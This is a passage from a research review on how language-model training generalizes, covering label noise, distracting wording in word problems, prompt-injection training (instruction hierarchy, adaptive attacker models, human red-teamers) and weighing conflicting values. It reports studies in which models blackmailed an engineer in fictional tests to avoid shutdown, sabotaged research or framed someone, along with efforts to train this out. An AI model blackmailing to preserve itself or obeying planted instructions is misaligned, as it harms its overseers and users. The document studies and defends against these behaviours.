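To test whether low confidence could reveal such errors, the researchers reversed 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained the model. Its confidence in those examples dropped. They then used confidence to flag suspicious examples in the original data, and two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. Kordi and colleagues found far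 fewer errors in their hardest bins, so the problem varies between datasets.

These results are not evidence about ambiguous meaning, because every training example had a single correct label and the model could not ask a question or report two answers. Variability also had little to do with whether people found an example unclear. Among the SNLI examples that several people labelled, disagreement went with low confidence, and variability added almost no information about disagreement once confidence was known. So the result favours training on examples that a model has only half learned, much like the facts that Gekhman and colleagues called "maybe known".

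### Tasks without a checkable answer

Many everyday requests are clearly worded but leave the standard of success unclear. Someone who asks for a friendlier web page, for example, has not said how friendly it should be or how to tell when it is finished. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks whose goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing, and compares the results with those on a complete version of the same task. This works when the researchers know what the user is meant to want. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that subjective qualities have no correct answer to check against, and that a request may be clear to one user and ambiguous to another.

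Programs can check mathematics but not friendliness, so training on checkable tasks would be more useful if it carried over to open-ended ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on sets of 5,000 prompts. Each set came from competition mathematics, questions on many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from an automatic checker or from a reward model that was trained on people's preferences and was not given the correct answers.

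The table shows accuracy on mathematics and programming tests. For two tests of open-ended conversation, it shows the share of comparisons won, as judged by another language model.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
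| Many subjects, checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training transferred to mathematics much better than mathematics training transferred to chat. Chat training produced 93% of the gain on MATH500 that mathematics training with a checker did. Mathematics training produced 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. The checker-trained models still improved a great deal at conversation without being trained on it, although Yin and colleagues emphasise how far they fell behind the chat-trained models. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to give a complete, orderly reply, which a base model often fails to do.

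Changing the reward alone added just 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with mathematics prompts, but 12.7 points with prompts from many subjects. Training with a reward model can improve a model's answers only if the prompts allow answers to differ in quality.

The results were similar with an 8-billion-parameter model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores, but chat training still beat mathematics training on AlpacaEval 2, 21.9% to 8.9%. Chat training also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. The reward model and the judges may still share preferences that many users don't have.

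These tests also reveal little about how a model handles an unclear request. They allow only one reply, so a clarifying question from one model would be judged against a finished answer from another that guessed what the user meant.

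## Familiar problems in changed, distracting or hostile wording

If a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, almost any language model can work out that the total is 21. But somebody could put the same problem to a model in at least three other ways:

- In a different form. A short program adds 12 and 9, and the model has to predict its output.
- With an irrelevant detail. The question mentions that 4 of the afternoon loaves are rye.
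- With hostile text. The sales figures are on a web page where somebody has planted an instruction to report a different total.

The sum is equally easy in every version, so a model that answers only the plain question correctly is failing because of the wording. Developers have plenty of plain questions to train on, but they can't foresee every way a question might be worded.

### The same procedure in words, graphs and code

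*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* compares planning problems written in everyday language, as graphs and as code. In one everyday example, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and combining and serving them takes 5. The first two steps can happen at the same time, so the shortest total time is 35 minutes. In the graph version, the model is given a list of which numbered step leads to which and must find the length of the longest path. In the code version, it is given a Python function that finds the longest path and must work out the function's output.

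The researchers trained models on 1,364 problems in one form and tested them on 225 problems in all three forms. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment with Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models of up to 8 billion. They tried reinforcement learning and also trained models to imitate bare answers, a larger model's worked solutions, or their own correct solutions. Models improved a great deal on the form they had trained on, but transfer to another form was mostly close to zero or negative. A few combinations of model and method showed some transfer, but their accuracy stayed far below that of models trained on the tested form.

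For comparison, the researchers trained the Qwen models on only the 802 easier problems, whose graphs had at most 14 steps and links in total. Every method except imitating bare answers raised accuracy on harder problems in the same form. In both experiments, they measured the change from an untrained model. The models that failed to transfer to a new form had trained on more problems, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failure.

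Mathematics and physics questions gave a similar result. The table shows the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after 20 training steps on one kind of question.

| Training questions | Mathematics in words | Mathematics in code | Physics in words | Physics in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in words | 40.5% | 48.5% | 15.5% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics in code | 24.0% | 58.5% | 18.0% | 42.5% |
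| Physics in words | 27.5% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 49.0% |
| Physics in code | 31.0% | 41.5% | 28.0% | 59.5% |

Models trained on mathematics in code did no better on mathematics in words than models trained on physics. Training on physics in code may have helped a little with physics in words, where the score was 28.0%, compared with 15.5% and 18.0% after the two kinds of mathematics training. The table doesn't include an untrained model, so it doesn't show which of these scores are improvements. With 200 test questions in each subject, each score also has a sampling error of about 3 points.

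The transfer is poor partly because the three forms require slightly different things of the model. The graph version states that the task is to find the longest path, and the code version includes the method, but in the version in words the model has to realise that some steps can overlap. After training on graphs alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model tended to add up the times of all the steps. In a problem about buying headphones, the buyer could watch a 10-minute video while reading reviews for 15 minutes, but the model counted both times and answered 44 minutes instead of 34. Training on graphs had given it practice at finding the longest path, but not at recognising when a question in words requires this.

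Practice on graphs still helped the same model later. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on graphs and then 40 on problems in words, it solved 78.2% of the problems in words, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on words alone and 53.8% after 40. Training in the reverse order gave only 43.1%. The benefit was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, at 63.1% compared with 61.3%, and it nearly vanished when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

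Even rewriting the questions in African American English, with every step and time kept the same, made them harder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 72.4%, and the accuracy of the small model trained only on words fell from 69.8% to 50.7%. The small model scored 57.3% on the dialect questions when it was trained on graphs first. The researchers did not train larger models because these already did reasonably well on the planning problems, so the lack of transfer may be mainly a weakness of small models.

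Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested a smaller change. They turned 100 of the GSM8K school word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions, but Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Some models may have seen the original questions in training, which would inflate their scores on the originals. Other researchers have argued that a more suitable statistical test finds no significant difference between the scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions.

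### An irrelevant detail

The same study is better known for a second change, adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On the full set of these questions, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% without the extra clause to 63.1% with it, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the much smaller Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%.

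Some of these clauses could also mislead a careful person. One question asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably wonder why the question makes it a condition. The scores therefore probably reflect some ambiguity in the questions as well as distraction.

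All of those models are now old, but models from 2025 still lost accuracy, though by very different amounts. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bengali, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when the problems contained two irrelevant details. The irrelevant details in *DAGGER* (2026), also in Bengali, concern the people, objects and events already in the problem, so a model can't filter them out by topic.

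*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added longer passages to questions from 11 datasets. Some passages were random documents or unrelated chats, and others were text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On AIME 2025, a math competition with 30 problems, the model-written passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.7% to 83.2% and gpt-oss-120b's from 93.0% to 90.0%, a loss of about one problem each. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further, from 76.0% to 41.4%.

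The losses were larger when a question required reading documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3% to 37.4% on one set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. A model can solve a mathematics problem while ignoring the text added around it, but to answer these questions it has to use the supplied text and decide which parts to believe. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. As added passages became more similar to the question, the models wrote more and answered correctly less often.

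Lee and colleagues report that performance fell by as much as 80%, but that figure is so high largely because they used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can reduce sharply. The model with that drop, a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 0.8% on one of the tool-use tests. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, its performance fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 45%.

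### Where the extra number does its damage

An ordinary word problem usually contains only the numbers needed to solve it. A model trained on thousands of these problems could do well by using every number, just as a model that has seen only clear questions can do well by always answering. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect something like this. They noticed that models tended to turn any statement into an operation, for example by multiplying when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

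Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the failure inside Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote one set of problems with misleading clauses and another with neutral clauses of the same length that contained the same numbers. In the bakery problem, a neutral clause might mention that the shop is at 4 Mill Lane. The neutral clauses did less harm, so the main problem is the suggestion that the number matters, rather than the extra length or the presence of another number.

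They then took 346 pairs of problems in which the model was right with the neutral clause and wrong with the misleading one. As the model processed the misleading version, they replaced its internal activations for the question with those from the neutral version. The replacement fully restored the probability of the correct answer up to about layer 22 of the model's 80. By layer 36 it restored only about 10% of the lost probability, because the misleading clause had already affected the rest of the computation.

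Separate experiments suggested that, between those layers, the model sets aside the story's details by layer 22, chooses its operations by layer 36, inserts the numbers at around layer 40, and then calculates. In the rye loaves problem, the model would therefore interpret the story correctly and be able to subtract 4 from 21, but it would be wrong to choose subtraction.

Qu and Gomes also found 134 attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that worked against using the misleading clause. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the model's wrong answers. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads in other layers corrected 19%, so some of the wrong answers were easy to change. Still, the difference suggests that the model had some ability to ignore the clause but used it too weakly. Better training might only need to strengthen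 that ability.

### Training with and without distractors

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained only on problems without irrelevant information can solve problems that contain it. They generated problems about the numbers of shops in different places. For example, a problem might state that an arts campus has 3 supermarkets and that a science park has one more Zion Market than the campus has supermarkets, then ask how many Zion Markets the park has. Irrelevant sentences give the numbers of other shops, often calculated from the numbers needed for the answer.

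Copies of Llama 3.2 1B were trained on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, with different numbers of distractors. The table shows how often they got every step of a solution right on new problems of the same lengths.

| Distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Moderate number | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% |

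The model trained on clean problems lost more than half of its accuracy when distractors appeared. An untrained model of this size would probably score close to zero on such a strict measure, so training on clean problems recovered at most 46% (35.9/78.0) of the supervision gap, and less if the untrained model would score above zero.

Training with a few distractors prepared the model fairly well for problems with many, and much better than training with none. On the problems with the most distractors, the model trained with few scored 60.6%, and the one trained with many scored 76.3%. By the same rough calculation, that is 79% of the gap.

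These results come from a single small model working on artificial problems. The copies trained with few or a moderate number of distractors did about 13 to 15 points worse on clean problems than the copy trained without any. Distractors alone can't easily explain that, because the copy trained with many showed no such drop, so the training sets or runs may have differed in some other way. Every copy did badly on problems of more than 15 steps.

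Yang and colleagues also found that distractors disrupted arithmetic. The copy trained on clean problems more often chose the right steps but miscalculated them. Qu and Gomes saw a different problem in a model 70 times as large, where the difficulty was in choosing the operations. Perhaps a very small model has less spare capacity, so extra sentences interfere with everything it does.

Examples in the prompt did not have the same effect as training. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the question it was about to answer, all without the irrelevant clause, and its accuracy barely changed. Eight solved examples of other questions that did contain irrelevant clauses didn't help either. Some weaker models improved a good deal with the first kind of prompt, and the researchers could not explain why. They doubt that fine-tuning would solve the problem, but the fine-tuning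 experiment they describe tested longer questions, not ones with irrelevant clauses. Training Phi-3.5 on questions with one additional relevant clause made it slightly better at those and worse at questions with two. Yang and colleagues' results are more encouraging, at least when the training problems contain distractors.

The training method also matters. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions with added noise and tested it with passages written to resemble the questions. Its average score fell from 24.6 to 16.7 after supervised fine-tuning, which they attribute to the model forgetting what it could do before. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised the score to 31.5. Adding a reward for quoting the useful part of the prompt raised it to 33.4. They used this second reward because a model can answer correctly by luck or from memory without ignoring the noise.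 For a 30-billion-parameter model, the reward for correct answers added less than a point, and both rewards together added 2.8 points. These comparisons don't include a model trained on the same questions without noise, so some of the improvement may come from practice in general.

### Text written to make the model fail

The rye loaves are in the question by accident or because a teacher wanted to test students' attention, but an instruction planted on a web page is meant to change what the model does. Researchers call this a prompt injection. To resist it, a model has to treat some text only as information, even when the text looks like an order.

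OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by their source. System messages from the company rank highest, followed by messages from the developer of an application, messages from the user, and finally text returned by a tool, such as a web page. In the cases considered here, the lower-ranking message is an attack, although legitimate instructions can also conflict.

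In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI built a set of training tasks for this purpose. In each task, a high-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as including the word "kiwi" in the reply, writing in a particular data format, or never revealing a PIN. The model then receives a lower-ranking message meant to make it break the rule, and a short program checks whether it did. The researchers kept the rules simple so that the reward would depend on resisting the attack and not on solving a puzzle. They graded with a program because a model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a less reliable judge.

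A second language model, without the usual safety restrictions, wrote the attacks during training. It tried each message on the model being trained, found out whether the rule had held, and revised the message. It could do this a limited number of times before submitting a final version. The attacking model never changed, but its messages had to become more effective as the other model improved.

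A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Without them, the trained model resisted slightly more attacks (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

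When the researchers trained GPT-5 Mini in this way, its average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also became more resistant to three kinds of attack absent from training: messages that impersonate a higher authority, messages from a separately trained attacking model, and messages from human testers. Its score on an internal test of prompt injection rose from 44% to 100%, but its score on a public test that includes injections rose only from 88% to 91%. The training slightly reduced how often the model's replies won comparisons with those of an older model, from 71% to 66%.

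Training on rules that are trivial to check also improved behaviour on some tasks that no program could grade, because grading them requires judgement. When the system message contained safety rules, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% of cases to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful.

The tasks were easy, but GPT-5 Mini trained against hard attacks throughout, because the attacking model searched for messages that would defeat its current version. The results therefore don't show that easy examples are enough to prepare a model for hard attacks. The easiest tasks did help, since removing the tasks with a single rule lowered average resistance from 95.7% to 92.4% when the harmless requests were also left out. But this comparison varied the difficulty of the rules, not the strength of the attacks. To test easy-to-hard generalization, researchers could train one copy of a model on weak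 attacks from a fixed list and another on attacks found by searching, then test both copies against equally strong attacks.

### Why an attacker is different

Attackers respond to what a model has learned, which makes hostile wording different from difficulties such as the length of a sum or the rarity of a fact. A thirty-digit sum stays the same length after a model learns to add twenty digits, and learning a common fact doesn't make a rare one rarer. But if training blocks one kind of hostile message, the attacker will try another, which may have been absent from both the training data and the test.

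Ordinary accuracy is an average over test cases that somebody chose without looking at the model's answers. Against an attacker, what counts is closer to the model's result on the worst case that the attacker can find:

Ordinary accuracy = average chance of success over the test cases

Accuracy under attack = lowest chance of success over all the messages the attacker can find

These can differ greatly. A model that fails on one hostile message in a thousand would score about 99.9% on a fixed test. But an attacker who tries a thousand messages at random has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. An attacker who learns from the model's replies will usually need fewer attempts.

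Guo and colleagues measured this with 127 paid testers, who could refine their attacks after seeing how the model responded. Successful testers shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini, after an average of 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the trained version, after an average of 52. Only 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained version worked, so it would have scored about 99.6% on a fixed test made up of such attempts.

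The 100% score on the internal injection test is misleading for the same reason. The messages in that test were fixed before the trained model existed. The human testers worked on different tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a perfect score on old attacks did not mean that new ones would fail. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against a frozen copy of the improved GPT-5 Mini. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose during training. With a second check for broken rules in each reply, the attacker improved more slowly, and the human testers' success rate fell from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%.

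This makes the supervision gap recovered difficult to apply, because that measure requires every model to face the same hard test. A trained model may resist the messages that defeat an untrained one but fail on others that didn't exist until someone searched for them. A fairer comparison would give the same attackers the same time and incentives against each model, much as Guo and colleagues did with their testers. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers of about the same skill and persistence.

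## Conflicting values and instructions

When a grieving person asks a model what it thinks of their late father's novel, the model may judge the book correctly and still have to choose between an honest reply and a kind one. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each value, and easy examples may contain no information about that.

### Why single-value cases leave priorities open

Suppose a model gives every possible reply a score and picks the reply with the highest one:

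Score = *a* × honesty + *b* × kindness

The weights *a* and *b* are positive. In many easy cases, only one of the two values is at stake. If a traveller asks when the last train leaves, a true answer and a false one can be equally polite, and the true one scores higher whatever *a* is. If two corrections of a spelling mistake are both true but only one is polite, the polite one scores higher whatever *b* is. Ten thousand examples like these would show that both values count, but they would fit *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 just as well as *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.

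Those two pairs of weights favour different replies about the novel. Suppose a frank reply rates 9 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and a flattering one rates 2 and 9. With equal weights, the frank reply wins by 12 to 11. If kindness counts double, the flattering reply wins by 20 to 15. Cases in which both values favour the same reply don't help distinguish between the weights either. If the novel were excellent, any positive weights would lead the model to praise it.

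Easy conflicts narrow the range of possible weights but may not narrow it enough. A dinner guest who smells gas should mention it, even if that embarrasses the host. If speaking up gains 9 points of honesty and loses 1 of kindness, then *a*/*b*, the weight of honesty divided by the weight of kindness, is more than 1/9. Nobody has to tell a stranger that their coat is ugly. If saying so would gain 1 point of honesty and lose 9 of kindness, *a*/*b* is less than 9. The choice about the novel depends on whether *a*/*b* is above or below 6/7, and these two examples allow either.

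This argument assumes that the training data show only which reply is better. If raters instead marked replies out of 100, taking off six marks for each lost point of honesty and four for each lost point of kindness, single-value cases would be enough to calculate that *a*/*b* is 1.5. This would work only if the raters used the same scale for both values and the two effects added up in the same way when the values conflict.

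*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) uses a similar formula with a single weight that runs from 0 (only honesty counts) to 1 (only helpfulness counts). It points out that benchmarks usually measure the two values separately, although everyday use requires trading one off against the other. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) estimates such weights from models' replies when being informative conflicts with being polite.

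### What fills the gap

A model trained only on cases that involve a single value will still give a grieving friend some answer when frankness and tact conflict, so something other than those cases must determine its priorities. It may have learned them in pretraining, from many examples of people being frank or tactful. A developer can also write the priorities down and train the model on the text, or add examples of conflicts to the training data.

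*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) provides evidence that pretraining affects the values of reward models. Among ten public reward models, those built on Llama favoured "agency", a psychological dimension that includes competence and achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured "communion", which covers warmth and relationships. The difference remained when the preference data and training method were identical, and it was already present in the underlying pretrained models.

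Written principles can steer a model too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, which trains a model on documents about its intended values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

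Written specifications for model behavior don't always resolve conflicts between values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports tests of twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. The tests exposed contradictory principles and ambiguous passages in the specifications. Models violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most.

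Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the argument about easy data almost directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading voyage. Before fine-tuning, they trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, which fit either priority because the charter and profit always favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

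The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with conflicts decided in favor of the opposing motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time, so a few conflicts outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The charter model also chose the ship that satisfied the charter less and less often as that ship's extra cost rose, whereas without the added conflicts it had chosen that ship regardless of cost. In ordinary conversation it endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

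### Training on dilemmas, reasons and principles

In 2025, researchers found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The model had a goal, such as serving American interests, and an unethical way to protect it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

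The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of fine-tuning, averaged over three tests that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Model behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of dilemmas, with reasoning about values | 29 million | about 3% |
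| Same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Model advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting almost the same temptation reduced misbehaviour by only 7 points. To get better responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect human decisions, and removed them before training on what it wrote. In the earlier examples, the model had often just ignored the temptation. In the new ones it still did the right thing, but it usually explained why in its visible reply rather than in a hidden chain of thought.

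In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold. It suggests letting automated defences act immediately when the effects are small and easy to reverse, but requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. It also recommends involving operations staff and the company's leaders in the decision.

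Training on dilemmas close to the tests did not improve results on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment's overall measure. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas close to the tests, but had not trained Claude Opus 4.5 on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

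The unfamiliar setting alone did not make the advice examples effective. As a last step in producing them, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly below the 22% without any added training. The content of the responses therefore seems to matter more than who faces the dilemma. The rewriting also complicates the efficiency comparison, because the 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas had not gone through it.

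Training on documents about principles also helped. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training models on texts that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Few of these documents resembled the tests, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think the models originally failed because safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits this explanation.

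Li and colleagues found that documents and examples work better together than separately. Using both reduced misbehaviour on similar tests from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. They also compared bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both improved behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In the first model, this fell from 20% of cases to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more detailed rules.

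Other results are less encouraging. Baines and colleagues gave models documents about seven rules and then fine-tuned them on examples of only five. The larger model's success rate on the other two rules was 53%, compared with 19% when it had read unrelated documents instead. A smaller model's rate was 37%, compared with 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored similarly on realistic chat and agent tests to models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Differences in the documents, the models and the later training could all explain why Anthropic had more success.

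None of this is quite easy-to-hard generalization, because *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't compare easy dilemmas with hard ones. It varies how closely the training examples resemble the tests and how well the responses explain the reasoning behind them. The advice examples were meant to be difficult, and most people would find the question about the power grid harder than whether to blackmail somebody. The advice examples also contain conflicts, so they could teach the model how to weigh one value against another, which single-value cases cannot do. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on lopsided conflicts, like the gas leak and the ugly coat, and another on close ones, like the novel, and then compare them on new close conflicts.

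### Trivial tasks with conflicting instructions

Conflicts between instructions are simpler in that the developer can decide in advance whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's training set IH-Challenge is used to teach models to follow a developer's rules even when a user tries to break them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) points out that it and a similar training set from NVIDIA leave out one kind of conflict.

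The researchers divide a task into goals and constraints. In "summarize this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is a constraint. Existing training sets contained conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals. In October 2026, the researchers published 9,544 examples of conflicts between two goals. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should put tags around the user's message without following the instruction in it. A short program produces both the right response and the wrong one, so nobody has to label the examples.

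The measure of success was the conflict resistance rate, which is a model's score on tasks with a conflicting instruction divided by its score on the same tasks without one. A model that scores 60% with the conflict and 80% without it has a rate of 75%. After training on the new examples, the rate rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, averaged over four benchmarks that cover rules, tasks, safety and tool use. Before training, for instance, the Qwen model tried to run an installation command it found in a software project's description. After training, it summarized the project and asked the user before installing anything.

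Adding the new examples to 6,306 examples of the older kinds also helped. Resistance was 18.0 points higher for Qwen and 10.5 points higher for Gemma than after training on the older examples alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra data, since the combined set was two and a half times as large. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every comparison.

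This comes closer to learning from easy examples, because the training tasks are trivial and the tests resemble real work. However, the examples were easy only to label. Small models often got them wrong before training, perhaps because they rarely receive pairs of instructions in which each is a command to edit the other. A few rates also rose above 100%, which means the model did better with a conflict than without one. The training set contained only conflicts, so the model may have learned to disregard the lower-ranking message too readily. The researchers also didn't test the trained models against attackers who could adapt to them.

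The models here learned a fixed ranking in which the system message takes priority over what the user wants, however strongly the user wants it. A fixed ranking can't settle the grieving friend's question, because even someone who generally puts honesty first might accept a small evasion to spare a great deal of pain.

### Whether priorities combine

Ten values form 45 pairs, so a model that could infer some priorities from others would save a lot of work. For example, if honesty outweighs justice and justice outweighs autonomy, then honesty should outweigh autonomy. This is a different kind of combination from chaining two reasoning skills in one problem, because the model must infer a comparison it was never shown.

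In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) used GPT-4o to help write 12,000 two-option dilemmas based on those three principles. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling lies about homework. Before training, Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters chose almost at random and often just picked the first option. After fine-tuning on dilemmas between two of the principles, in which the same principle always won, they followed that priority in more than 98% of new dilemmas of the same kind and in more than 90% of the human-written ones, of which there were only 60. The training examples never stated the priority.

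The researchers could also reverse a learned priority without training on the opposite one. They took the difference between the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning, removed the part that had taught it to answer in the right format, and subtracted the rest. In most cases, the 3-billion-parameter model then followed the reverse priority nearly as well as a model trained on it. But when they combined the changes for two pairs to get the change for the third, the results were close to random. The changes were nearly perpendicular, with angles of more than 80 degrees between them.

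This failure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Agarwal and Choudhury combined the parameters of separately trained models, so no model could learn both priorities and connect them in training. A fairer test of whether priorities carry over would be to train one model on conflicts between honesty and justice and between justice and autonomy, then test it on conflicts between honesty and autonomy.

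Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, had more success by looking at a model's internal activations. They wrote requests that put two values in tension, such as how to knock down a wasp nest without professional help, and told the model which value to put first. Another language model judged how far each response preserved each value. The researchers then looked for a pattern in the activations that would predict which value a response had favoured. In its simplest form, their prediction is:

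Margin for value *i* over value *j* = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × *z*

Here *z* is the position of the model's activations along an axis that all the values share, and each value has its own number λ. If λ is 0.4 for harmlessness, 0.3 for privacy and −0.5 for helpfulness, the margin for harmlessness is 0.9*z* over helpfulness and 0.1*z* over privacy. A researcher can therefore estimate the λs from labeled pairs and predict the outcome for an unlabeled pair.

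For five models, these predictions had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81. AUROC is the chance that the method scores a response that favoured one value higher than a response that favoured the other, so guessing would give 0.5. The method did best on conflicts that involved helpfulness or autonomy, and worse on conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. When the researchers had few pairs to estimate from, they also ranked some pairs of values in the wrong order, including honesty and privacy. A small error can reverse the order of two values with similar numbers, and for some protective pairs the shared axis contained little useful information.

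The axis may mostly separate doing what the user wants from protecting someone, which would help little with a conflict between two kinds of protection. But it reflects more than refusal, because removing the pattern associated with refusals left most of the predictive power. Pushing the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along the predicted directions also changed its responses. On a scale from −100 to 100, the judged balance between two values moved by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for directions learned from the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones. However, the researchers combined the pairs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained to resolve some conflicts would resolve the others correctly.

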